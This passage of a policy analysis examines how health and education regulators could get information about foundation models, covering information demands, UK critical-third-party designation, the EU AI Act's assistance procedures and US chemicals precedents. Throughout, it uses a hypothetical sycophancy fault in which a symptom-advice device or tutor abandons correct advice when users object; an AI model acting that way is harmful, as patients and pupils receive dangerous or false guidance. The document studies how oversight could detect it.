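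A developer is more likely to send a long reply that contains little useful information than to refuse a request. Regulators can prevent some of this by asking for specific items that the developer either has or does not have.

| Question that invites a thin answer | Question that is harder to avoid |
|---|---|
| How do you address sycophancy? | In how many test conversations did this version withdraw a correct answer after the user objected, and out of how many? |
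| Is the model suitable for children? | Send every test result for users under 18, or state that you have none. |
| Do you tell customers about changes? | List each change to this version since January, with the date you told customers. |
| Have there been any incidents? | How many customers have reported this fault, and when did you receive the first report? |

A regulator should also ask for copies of existing test reports, since lawyers have less opportunity to reword documents that engineers have already written for their own use. For large collections of logs, it should ask for a sample, since it may otherwise receive millions of conversations that it has no way to search.

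False answers can do more damage than late ones because the regulator may act on them. In 2023 Ofcom asked TikTok about the use of its parental controls for a report on child safety. TikTok supplied inaccurate figures, and Ofcom had to change the report. Ofcom fined the company £1.875 million in 2024. It learned of the error because TikTok reported it, and regulators often cannot tell a wrong figure from a right one. A health regulator could check some of a developer's figures by rerunning a few hundred of the test conversations behind them.

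Under the AI Act, a developer can be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and remains responsible if its lawyers answer for it. For a developer with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine of 3% would be €300 million. The AI Office would be unlikely to seek that much for a reply a week late. It could more sensibly treat an answer that lacks detail as grounds for evaluating the model under Article 92, which would let it find out how the model behaves without relying on the developer's description.

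### Regulators that hear about products too late

A regulator needs to know a product is coming before it can ask about it. On 16 November 2026 four UK regulators (the FCA, Ofcom, the Information Commission and the Competition and Markets Authority) wrote jointly to ministers about personal AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as shopping on a user's behalf. According to the DRCF (2026), the forum through which they cooperate, the letter also set out what they expect of firms launching these products.

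Some firms had approached the regulators early, but the regulators told ministers that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). The passage does not include the firms' names or number, so it is better evidence of the regulators' frustration than of the size of the problem.

All four members of the forum have legal powers to demand information and deal regularly with large technology companies. If they struggle to hear about products before launch, a schools inspectorate without those powers or regular contacts will probably do worse. The MHRA and Ofsted are not members, so a developer that spoke early to all four regulators might still never mention its plans for patients or pupils.

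*Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement published on 30 October by the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), explains how existing law applies to AI agents. Loosemore, who once worked on digital services in government, criticises ministers for not publishing a similar position on agents that use public services. His point also applies to schools and hospitals. A government department can tell developers what it wants to know before a launch, even if it has no power to compel an answer.

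### Should sector regulators be able to reach the model?

Financial regulation has produced the most detailed British discussion of this question. In January 2026 the FCA began a review, led by its executive director Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), published on 6 July, sets out the review's seven recommendations.

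Press coverage of the Mills Review concentrated on its recommendation about general-purpose AI models. *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Mills's concern that more than a quarter of UK consumers already trust chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for financial advice, often without realising that the usual protections do not apply. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) says Mills nonetheless found the FCA's remit broadly sound and proposed only a review, within three to six months, of general-purpose models outside it. The FCA would then amend its guidance, recommend a change in the law, or leave things as they are.

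Deloitte says this review covers savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. These topics would give the FCA a reason to study how people use general-purpose chatbots, but a study does not oblige a developer to answer the FCA's questions.

Mills also suggested that the FCA seek new powers in the longer term. One option is the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the government apply FCA rules to a particular activity without requiring everyone who does it to become an authorised firm. It could suit chatbots, since a developer might have to answer the FCA's questions about investment advice without the FCA supervising the rest of its business. Mills also proposed stronger powers over suppliers that many financial firms depend on, and direct powers under consumer protection law.

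Another recommendation is to expand the FCA's AI Lab so that it can assess models used in financial services and rely less on developers' own assessments. The FCA could start without new powers, because much of the testing needs only paid access to the models.

Financial firms had a commercial reason to welcome the Mills Review. The law firm TLT says regulated firms are at a competitive disadvantage if they have duties that an AI platform offering similar guidance does not. A policy adviser at PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers, supported reconsidering the remit for similar reasons (International Adviser, *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*). Competitors' complaints are weak evidence that consumers need protection, but the FCA's surveys suggest that consumers misunderstand their position.

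The FCA responded on 19 October in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a speech by Rusu (2026), its chief data, information and intelligence officer. EconoTimes reports that the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into existing work, but does not identify the seventh. Rusu asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information, but set no deadline. Disclaimers may stop some people from trusting a chatbot too much, but they don't give the FCA any information about how often the chatbot is wrong.

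There are good reasons not to give every sector regulator power over foundation models. In *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle asked 19 UK regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI. If each sent a developer 40 questions, the developer would have 760 to answer, many about the same model versions, update notices and logs. Regulators in other countries would add their own questions. Each regulator would also need staff who could understand the answers, and AI companies pay such people far more than a regulator such as a schools inspectorate can.

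Large developers could bear the cost, but a small one might forbid medical and educational uses in its terms of use. Patients and pupils would then have fewer products to choose from, or would use the general chatbot anyway.

These objections are strong against making 19 regulators supervise developers, but much weaker against letting a regulator ask a developer a few questions about a product it already oversees. The MHRA's information notice is already close to this. A similar power for education could be limited to the model version in the tutoring firm's product, and to cases where the firm has failed to provide an answer. Regulators could also share one form. If it contained the eight common questions and five more from each of the 19 regulators, a developer would have to answer 103 questions instead of 760.

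A power tied to a regulated product would not cover a general chatbot that tells a man his chest pain is indigestion. To cover such chatbots, a government would have to extend the health regulator's remit to some of their uses, or rely on a consumer regulator to ask the medical questions.

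## Direct oversight of suppliers many firms depend on

Financial regulators in the UK and the EU can already oversee some technology companies that they do not license. Lawmakers gave them this power largely because many banks and insurers had moved their computing to a few cloud companies. If many banks run payments on one company's servers, a fault there can stop payments at all of them at once, however well each bank is run. The law therefore lets regulators deal directly with the supplier, but only over its services to financial firms. UK law calls such a supplier a critical third party, and the government's formal decision to name one is a designation.

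Designation gives regulators narrower oversight than a licence does. A bank needs permission before it can take deposits, and its regulators then supervise the whole business. A cloud company can serve banks without permission. If it is designated, regulators oversee only the resilience of its services to UK financial firms, meaning how well those services withstand and recover from problems, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. Under the regulators' joint guidance, the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024), a supplier must not imply that designation is a form of approval.

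Direct oversight is attractive to a health or education regulator because a designated supplier has to report regularly, even when nobody suspects a fault, whereas a regulator that relies on an information power has to know what to ask.

### The UK regime step by step

Parliament created the regime in 2023 by adding a chapter to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. A designation normally proceeds as follows.

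1. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority or the FCA recommends a supplier to the Treasury. The Treasury can also act without a recommendation.
2. The Treasury considers whether a failure or disruption "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". It must take into account how important the services are to essential activities, and how many financial firms use them and of what type.
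3. The Treasury consults the three regulators and gives the supplier written notice and a reasonable time to respond.
4. The Treasury makes regulations that name the supplier, and the three regulators begin to oversee it jointly.

The Treasury announced its first four designations on 10 July 2026, which took effect on 13 July: Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. In its press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the Treasury said that the law sets no limit on the number of suppliers and that more may follow. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the Treasury named five more in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine.

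The table lists the main things a designated supplier has to produce. The last column gives what each might contain if the supplier were a foundation model developer.

| What the supplier produces | When | Possible content for a foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Within three months of designation, then every year | Weaknesses the developer has found, and how it controls updates |
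| Map of the resources behind each service | Within 12 months, with updates at least yearly | Model versions, data centres and the developer's own suppliers |
| Scenario tests | Within 12 months, then at least yearly | Whether customers would keep a working service after a bad update |
| Rehearsal of its incident plan with customers | Within 12 months, then at least every two years | How quickly it can warn the firms that use the model |
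| Incident reports | As soon as practicable, with updates and a final report | What went wrong, why, and which customers it affected |
| Review by an appointed expert | When a regulator requires one | Independent tests of the model |

The supplier normally has 30 working days after resolving an incident to send the final report, which must describe the root causes and how likely the incident is to recur. Regulators can also ask for the results of tests that the supplier ran for its own purposes. The guidance warns suppliers not to rely on certificates, because an audit may confirm that a company has a recovery plan without showing that the plan works. The same caution would apply to a developer that offered a certificate instead of its test results.

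The supplier's customers also receive much of this information, including incident reports, test results and a redacted copy of the annual self-assessment. Under the guidance, suppliers should adopt "transparency by default" towards them. This access is a clear advantage over the FDA's master files, which device makers cannot read.

A regulator can order a designated supplier to take a specific action or to stop one. In the earlier example of twelve devices, the developer planned to retire a model before two device makers could get their updates cleared. A health regulator with this power could order the developer to keep that model running, although the developer could appeal to a tribunal.

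The heavier sanctions are attaching conditions to a supplier's services and banning it from serving financial firms. The regulators can use them only if doing so would not itself threaten financial stability, so a ban is least likely for the suppliers that financial firms depend on most. The chapter also allows public censure, but does not list fines among its disciplinary measures.

It is too early to judge the results. The first four suppliers had to submit their self-assessments by 13 October 2026 and have until July 2027 to complete their maps and first scenario tests.

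### The European and American versions

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Under it, the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities jointly decide which technology providers are critical to the financial sector. They consider how a large failure at the provider would affect financial services, how important the dependent firms are, how much those firms rely on the provider for critical functions, and how easily they could switch. Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and the authorities use data from these registers to make their decisions.

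The provider's lead overseer is whichever of the three authorities is responsible for the group of customers with the largest combined assets, so a provider used mostly by large banks would answer to the banking authority. The lead overseer can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. If a provider withholds information, the lead overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about €274,000 a day, far more than the FTC's daily penalty for ignoring an order, and about €50 million in total.

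The first list, in November 2025, had 19 providers, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*. The Star's *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) mentions IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services alongside the large cloud companies. None of the 19 mainly developed foundation models.

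UK law can cover any kind of supplier, while the EU's DORA covers only technology providers, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* points out. Under DORA, financial firms can keep using a critical provider from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary there within 12 months of designation. The UK asks only for a contact person and a British address for legal documents, which would help regulators less if a developer ignored their letters.

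The US Bank Service Company Act of 1962 has no designation step. When a federally supervised bank contracts out a covered service, its regulator can examine the supplier's work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. A contract with one bank is enough, and the bank must tell the regulator about it within 30 days. The Act describes covered services in terms that predate cloud computing, such as bookkeeping, statistical work and similar functions. A company that supplied a model for checking loan applications would probably fit that description, but a company whose chatbot helps bank staff write emails could dispute that it does.

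### Could the Treasury designate a model developer?

The UK definition does not exclude a foundation model developer that supplies financial firms. The FCA took this view before the Treasury had designated any suppliers. A news article from the law firm Pinsent Masons, *FCA*, quotes the regulator as saying the regime could cover "the systemic use of a common AI model", including biased data and a lack of robustness.

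The joint guidance gives a similar example, in which several firms rely on one supplier's AI model. The model could lead them all to behave the same way in the market. For instance, their software might sell the same shares as prices fell, making the fall worse. If the model then stopped working as intended, the consequences could spread across the financial system.

Bias fits less obviously into a regime that covers only resilience. Whether it is covered depends largely on the guidance's definition of disruption, which includes a service "not performing as intended". If an update caused a model to misread loan applications at 20 banks, this would be a disruption even though every server was running normally. A bias present since the model's release is a harder case, because the service would be performing as it always had and the developer could say that it had never promised anything better.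 Even if a bias counted as a disruption, the regulators would have to connect it to a threat to the financial system. Unfair treatment of some customers would be a concern under other rules, but would not necessarily meet that test.

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Treasury Committee, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*). The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions in 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*). Computer Weekly reported that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury". The committee had also accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach. In a letter of 1 April, the Bank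 of England's deputy governor denied that this described the Bank (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

The July designations dealt with the cloud part of the recommendation. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the committee welcomed them and said that the government "may need to consider" designating specific AI firms as their use in finance grows. This is softer than the committee's January request. The government has kept the option open by describing designation as a rolling process.

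The financial regulators are at least collecting evidence about how much firms depend on AI suppliers. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. The figure suggests that finance relies heavily on outside AI, but it doesn't measure reliance on any one developer. If ten developers had equal shares, each would be behind only about 5% of high-materiality systems. Better data should follow from 18 March 2027, when many financial firms will have to submit annual registers of their important suppliers. The FCA expects to use these registers in recommending designations.

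### Models that banks rent through a cloud company

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to foundation models, including other developers' models, through their cloud platforms. Designating these companies may therefore let regulators obtain information about some models even if the models' developers are not on the Treasury's list.

The easiest case is a model made by the cloud company's own group, such as Google's Gemini. The Act lets the regulators demand information from other companies in a designated supplier's group if they reasonably need it to oversee the supplier. The regulators could therefore ask the group company that develops the model about it.

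The regulators cannot use the Act to question an independent developer merely because a designated platform sells its model. The platform must, however, take reasonable steps to ensure that essential suppliers in its own chain give the regulators access to relevant information. The guidance includes AI models among the resources a platform might put on its map, and expects the platform to tell regulators and customers which parts of its supply chain are essential.

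But that duty applies only if the model is essential to a service whose disruption could threaten the financial system. Hosting banks' payment systems probably qualifies, but renting out a model that a few banks use to summarise meetings would not. The platform's existing contracts with developers may also not provide for this access, and the guidance allows the platform to wait until the first suitable renewal or revision before changing them.

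Financial regulators would also ask about banking. If a model approved a refund after a customer's third complaint, they might learn that it gives in to insistent users. The same weakness could make the symptom-advice device withdraw its advice to call an ambulance, but the financial regulators would have no particular reason to think of patients. A health regulator would have to find out that they had this information and persuade them to share it.

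### Counting the hospitals that depend on one model

Before a health ministry could designate a developer under a similar law, it would have to measure how much health providers depend on that developer. Health regulators generally do not collect the information needed to do this, so the figures below are invented.

Suppose a country has 100 hospitals and three products run on the same foundation model. Forty hospitals offer patients the symptom-advice device, 30 use software that drafts discharge letters, and 20 use a booking assistant. Adding these figures gives 90, but some hospitals use more than one of the products. Fifteen use both the device and the letter software, ten use the device and the booking assistant, and five use the letter software and the booking assistant. Those last five also use the device, so they have all three products. The number of hospitals that depend on the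 model is:

40 + 30 + 20 − 15 − 10 − 5 + 5 = 65

The final 5 adds back the hospitals with all three products, which the subtractions had removed completely. A ministry that counted each product separately would find 40, 30 and 20 hospitals and might conclude that nothing had a majority of the market. It would find the 65 only if the maker of every product named the model it uses.

The ministry would then have to decide which uses matter. Without the booking assistant, the total is 40 + 30 − 15, or 55. If the maker of the letter software could switch to another model within an hour, an outage would be a serious problem mainly for the 40 hospitals with the symptom-advice device. The financial regime sets no number at which designation becomes automatic, and a health version probably shouldn't either, because ten large emergency departments may matter more than 50 small clinics.

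Dependence on particular models would be harder to measure in education, because schools may not know which models their products use, and pupils also use free chatbots. The UK's personalised-learning companies could be using two models between them or a dozen.

### Wrong answers and outages

The financial regime is designed mainly to deal with outages. Morrison Foerster gives the example of a cloud outage in October 2025 that affected numerous financial firms. The sycophancy fault is different because the service keeps running while it gives bad advice.

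Suppose the symptom-advice device handles 500 conversations a week at each of the 40 hospitals, or just over a million a year in total. A four-hour outage would interrupt about 480 conversations, and every hospital would notice it almost immediately. Suppose also that in one conversation in 1,000, a patient with urgent symptoms disputes correct advice. If the model wrongly changes its advice in 6% of those conversations, about 62 patients a year will receive dangerous advice. If an update raised that rate to 9%, the total would rise to about 94, but nobody at the average hospital would notice the increase from 1.6 cases a year to 2.3.

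The financial rules, as written, would handle this badly. A supplier has to report an incident only if it causes serious disruption or endangers firms' data or other assets. The definition of an incident includes "a series of linked events", so 62 cases could count as one incident, but someone would have to discover that they were linked. The supplier only has to report near misses as aggregate figures in its self-assessment.

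A health regime could adapt an existing requirement. Designated suppliers must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each important service, including at least one measure of time, such as four hours offline. The guidance also allows other measures, so a health regulator could set a maximum failure rate in tests with patients who object, like the one in the change control plan described earlier. The developer would have to report any rate above that maximum, even if no hospital had complained.

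The legal test would also need different wording. A better test would be whether a fault in the supplier's model could seriously harm patients or pupils across many institutions. A test based on stability would miss a fault that affects sixty-two patients over a year, or a tutor that agrees that a quarter is larger than a third. In schools, an outage is usually less serious than wrong explanations, because a teacher can take over for an afternoon but may not hear about errors that continue for months.

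### Staff and legislation

Direct oversight would require staff to read the reports. In finance, three well-resourced regulators share the work but have not settled how to pay for it. *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (Financial News, 2026) reports that they are consulting on this until 19 January 2027. Many medical device regulators already charge the companies they oversee and could add a fee for designated developers. Ofsted's staff are employed to judge teaching and would have little use for a map of a developer's data centres. Since a few developers supply much of the market, it would make sense for one technical team to serve both health and education.

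In the UK, Parliament would also have to pass a law, because the existing power covers only suppliers to financial firms. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, included a power to designate critical suppliers to essential services, which included health care but not schools. But the Bill was about the security and continuity of computer systems, so it would probably not cover bad medical advice from a system that was working normally.

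Copying the financial statute would miss suppliers that serve regulated firms indirectly. A bank often contracts directly with its cloud company, which therefore clearly provides a service to a regulated firm. A hospital that uses the symptom-advice device has no direct contract with the model's developer, so a health law would have to include suppliers that serve hospitals through another company. An education law would have the same problem with schools and tutoring firms.

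The American approach may suit medical devices better. Under a law modelled on the Bank Service Company Act, a device maker would tell its regulator which model it rented, and the regulator could examine the developer's work on that model as if the device maker had done it. Nobody would have to show that 65 hospitals depended on the model, so the regulator could investigate a fault while only two hospitals had the device. A developer with many medical customers might face repeated examinations, but regulators could limit these by examining each model version once and using the results for every device. Such a law would do little for the tutoring service in England, because no regulator examines the tutoring firm.

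## Requests to another authority

A health or education regulator that has no power over a developer can request model-level information from another public authority that already holds it or can compel the developer to supply it. Sometimes a law obliges the other authority to help; otherwise, the regulator has to rely on goodwill.

The other authority can help in three ways:

- It can pass on what it already holds, such as test results that the developer sent last year.
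- It can use its own information power to get an answer that the sector regulator needs.
- It can join the sector regulator in investigating the model or product.

The other authority can pass on information it already holds, which takes the least effort, but it may never have asked about patients or pupils. If it puts the sector regulator's question to the developer, the answer will take longer but be more useful. A joint investigation would need the most staff, but it would suit the sycophancy fault well because an AI authority has powers over the developer and a device regulator can recognise dangerous advice.

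### An EU investigation that cannot finish

The European Commission's *Article 75*, as amended in July 2026, obliges the AI Office to help a market surveillance authority in one situation, when the authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model. The authority can then send the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75(3). The table applies these conditions to the symptom-advice device and draws on Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

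| Condition | How the device regulator could meet it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant is a market surveillance authority | The Act normally gives this role to the body that already enforces device law | The country may have chosen a different body |
| It is investigating a high-risk AI system | The device probably needs outside certification under EU device law, which would make it high-risk | The high-risk rules do not cover medical devices yet |
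| It cannot finish without information about the model | It can show that the device gives in to patients, but not whether the model is the cause | If its own tests already prove a breach, it does not need the information |
| It has made all appropriate efforts to get the information | It has asked the device maker and the developer, and kept the replies | It sent one email and gave up |
| The request gives reasons | It names the model version, the missing facts and their bearing on the case | It asks for "everything on sycophancy" |

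If the regulator meets these conditions, the AI Office must reply without delay and within 30 days. It must supply whatever information it "considers to be relevant" to deciding whether the device complies with the Act, which gives it discretion over what to include.

Suppose the device regulator asks the AI Office for the developer's tests with patients who object, and for complaints about the same fault from other customers. The AI Office would probably supply the tests, but it might leave out a complaint from the tutoring firm because a maths tutor seems unrelated to a medical device. The regulator could prevent this by explaining in its request that the same fault in both products would suggest that the model is the cause, since the products give it different instructions.

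Thirty days is short if the AI Office does not already have the information. Article 75(3) provides for the AI Office to enforce access, which implies that it would use its power to question developers. If it spends a week on the regulator's request and another week checking the reply, the developer has about 16 days to answer. A developer could search for one set of test results in that time, but probably not for every complaint it has received about agreeable answers.

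The AI Office might also refuse. Article 75(3) applies the procedure that national authorities use when they ask each other for help with ordinary products. Under that procedure, an authority can refuse if answering would substantially impair its own work. It is unclear how readily the AI Office could rely on this exception.

### A route that medical devices may lose before it opens

The high-risk rules do not apply to stand-alone systems until December 2027 or to medical devices until August 2028, so Article 75(3) applies to almost nothing yet. This is probably why there seems to be no public record of anyone using it.

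Products already on the market get more time to comply. If the symptom-advice device goes on sale in June 2028, the high-risk rules will cover it only once its design changes significantly. Replacing the model would probably count as a significant change. A routine update that the developer makes under the same model name might not, although it could alter the device's advice just as much. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they do not change, and that deadline might apply to a device that public hospitals use.

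Lawmakers argued about medical devices throughout the negotiations on the July 2026 amendments. According to the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* of MedTech Europe, an industry association, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into device law. The member states wanted both sets of rules to apply in parallel and prevailed. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a compromise in which the Commission can limit duplicate requirements.

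A separate reform of device law could reverse this outcome. The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that products in Section B are exempt from the high-risk requirements unless the Commission later applies particular ones to them. The Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform in early December 2026, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the warning about the AI Act is somewhat persuasive.

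If the move to Section B becomes law, a device regulator may never have a breach of the high-risk rules to investigate, and it cannot use Article 75(3) without one. The reform's supporters reasonably want to spare device makers from meeting two sets of requirements, but they could do this and still let device regulators ask the AI Office about models.

### When the developer sells the product itself

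The position changes if the model's developer also sells the finished product. Since the July amendments, the AI Office alone enforces the Act for most systems that a developer, or another company in its group, builds on the developer's own model. The exceptions include medical devices, critical infrastructure, and some systems used by banks, police forces and courts, but not education. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that national authorities supervise the excepted systems.

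| Product, once the high-risk rules apply | Who enforces the AI Act | What the national authority can request | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring service from an independent firm | The national authority | Information about the model | 30 days |
| Tutoring service from the developer | The AI Office | That the AI Office look into a suspected breach | Four months to say whether it will act |
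| Symptom-advice device from the developer | The device regulator | Information about the model | 30 days |

Suppose a national authority hears in September that an AI tutor built by a model developer agrees with pupils who insist on wrong answers. Under Article 75(2a), the authority can ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The authority must name the company, describe the facts and their effects, identify the provisions it thinks the company has broken, and have good reasons for its suspicion. The AI Office must "take utmost account" of the request but does not have to open a case, and it may take until January to say whether it will.

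If the AI Office acts, it must report major developments and the outcome to the country's single point of contact, the body that handles such correspondence. These reports cannot include confidential information, so the national authority might learn that the developer has promised to fix the tutor but not how often the tutor fails.

A sector regulator could learn more if the AI Office appoints outside experts to help it monitor the product. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the AI Office must share information from this monitoring with the relevant national authorities. However, recipients can use information collected under that article only for the purposes of the AI Act. A schools inspectorate, for example, probably could not cite an AI tutor's failure rate in a report on a school.

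Putting the AI Office in charge may well protect pupils better, because it can examine the model and the tutor together. A national authority would have to investigate the tutor and then request information about the model. But the education authority has no right to see the evidence, even though it would know how nine-year-olds react to false praise.

Member states were also slow to name their single points of contact. An April 2026 copy of the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists one for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those eight still needed final national approval. Some of the other 19 may have chosen a body without notifying the Commission, or have chosen one since. A country without a contact point cannot send a request under Article 75(2a).

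### Rights bodies, experts and joint investigations

Article 77 of the AI Act gives national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, a separate right to information. The right covers the stand-alone high-risk systems, including educational ones, but not medical devices. After the July amendments, a rights body sends its request to the market surveillance authority, which must hand over information it holds under the Act and, where necessary, request more from the product's maker.

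If the documents do not answer the question, the rights body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests. Suppose parents complain that the tutor abandons correct explanations sooner when a pupil writes in a second language. An equality body could ask for a test that uses the same 200 conversations in fluent and less fluent versions, and the authority would have to arrange it within a reasonable time. A schools inspectorate could request such a test only if its government had listed it as a body that protects fundamental rights. The results would show how the finished tutor behaves, but the authority might still need the AI Office's help to find the cause.

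A market surveillance authority can also ask for help from the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Under Springlex's *Article 14 Requests for support by market surveillance authorities*, the authority has to explain why the help is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request, based partly on how busy the experts are. If it agrees, the Commission appoints one expert to lead the work and two to contribute. Even three people who understand language models could help a small device regulator frame its questions.

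Article 74(11) lets national authorities and the Commission propose joint investigations into categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two member states. Medical chatbots that omit urgent advice could be such a category from 2028. The AI Office would coordinate an investigation, but neither the Commission nor another national authority has to accept a proposal.

Article 88(2), the most flexible provision, lets a market surveillance authority ask the Commission to use its powers over model developers where this would help the authority with its tasks under the Act. The authority does not need a stalled high-risk investigation to make the request, but the provision sets no deadline and does not require the Commission to share what it finds. A device regulator has few tasks under the Act before August 2028, so it would find such a request hard to justify now.

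### How US agencies nominate chemicals

US chemicals law gives several agencies a standing way to use one agency's powers. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order companies to test chemicals and hand over unpublished studies. Other agencies need the same data for their own work, so Congress created the Interagency Testing Committee, through which they can tell the EPA which chemicals matter to them.

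The EPA's *Interagency Testing Committee* lists 14 member organisations, including the FDA, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers.

1. OSHA finds that it does not know how quickly a solvent passes through workers' skin.
2. The committee, which is supposed to meet every six months, adds the solvent to its Priority Testing List and sends the list to the head of the EPA.
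3. The EPA adds the solvent to its rule on unpublished studies.
4. Companies that make or import the solvent send in lists or copies of their studies, including unfinished ones.
5. If the studies do not answer OSHA's question, the EPA can require new tests.

The third step can be quick. According to the EPA's *Reporting Health and Safety Data Under TSCA section 8(d)*, the agency can add up to 50 of the committee's chemicals a year by an immediate final rule. For other chemicals, it has to publish a proposal and consider comments. In June 2021, the EPA used the full allowance to demand studies on 50 substances. Thirty were flame retardants, a group the Consumer Product Safety Commission was studying for risks in household goods.

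The rule covers any study of any effect on health or the environment, so companies cannot easily withhold a study by arguing that it falls outside the rule. An equivalent rule for AI would cover any test of how a model behaves, including internal tests that the developer never planned to publish.

New tests took far longer. By law, the EPA is supposed to begin a proceeding within 12 months of a priority listing, but it rarely did, according to *What is the TSCA Interagency Testing Committee (ITC)?*, an older EPA page. The agency blamed the time and resources that a formal test rule requires. Two major lawsuits clarified its duties but did little to reduce the work, and the agency turned to other tools, such as binding agreements with companies.

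OSHA's request for skin absorption data is the best-documented case. The committee designated about 80 chemicals for these tests, mostly in the early 1990s. The EPA issued its final test rule in April 2004, more than a decade after most of the designations, and the rule covered 34 of the chemicals.

It is harder to tell how active the committee is now. The EPA's web page, updated in March 2026, describes meetings and reports every six months, but its text is almost identical to the January 2021 version, apart from the new name of the Department of Defense. The page is therefore good evidence that the committee exists in law but only weak evidence that it is active.

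Other agencies also receive information without a nomination. Under the statute, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the EPA must pass on information about exposure to a chemical if another federal law could reduce that exposure. It must also run a system for distributing companies' submissions to other federal agencies. In January 2025 the EPA (2025) announced an agreement with OSHA that covers notification, complaints, inspections and protocols for exchanging confidential information. The two agencies had worked together before, but they took nearly half a century to reach this formal agreement on chemicals already in use.

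A committee for AI models could include the regulators of medical devices, schools and banks. If the device regulator raised sycophancy towards patients and the education regulator raised sycophancy towards pupils, the committee would recognise these as the same fault. An AI authority could then send each developer a single demand for its existing sycophancy tests.

The chemicals timetable would be too slow for individual models. A nomination might wait six months for the next meeting, and the AI authority might take another 12 months to act on it, by which time the developer may have replaced the model several times. A committee should therefore nominate failure modes instead of individual models, and require results for every version on sale. It should also concentrate on tests that developers have already run, since the EPA found it much easier to collect existing studies than to order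 new ones.

Under existing law, such a committee for AI would not have the same effect in the United States, because no federal agency has power over model developers like the EPA's power over the companies it regulates. The EU has the AI Office and could start informally. National authorities could agree on ten questions twice a year and send them to the AI Office together, which would take less of its time than answering each country separately.

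### Confidentiality as a gateway and a barrier

An authority that wants to help may not be legally free to share what it knows. Developers give regulators commercially sensitive information, and most countries have laws that punish officials who leak it. These laws usually include exceptions, which lawyers call gateways, that let officials share the information in specified circumstances.

| Law | What it protects | Main gateway to another regulator |
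|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Confidential information that authorities obtain under the Act | Exchange between EU authorities |
| US Trade Secrets Act | Confidential business information that federal employees hold | A disclosure that another law authorises |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Confidential answers to the FTC | Law enforcement agencies that promise confidentiality and use the answers only for enforcement |
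| FDA disclosure rules | Confidential submissions to the FDA | Other federal agencies, under a written agreement, but with large exceptions for device information |
| UK Data Protection Act 2018 | Non-public information about businesses that the data regulator obtains | Consent, the regulator's own functions, or the public interest |
| UK Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | Confidential information that financial regulators receive | Consent, or recipients and purposes listed in regulations |

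*Article 78* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but under paragraph 4 they keep their rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. The Commission can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. This might one day let the MHRA or the FDA learn what the AI Office knows about a model, though the Act does not oblige the Commission to share it.

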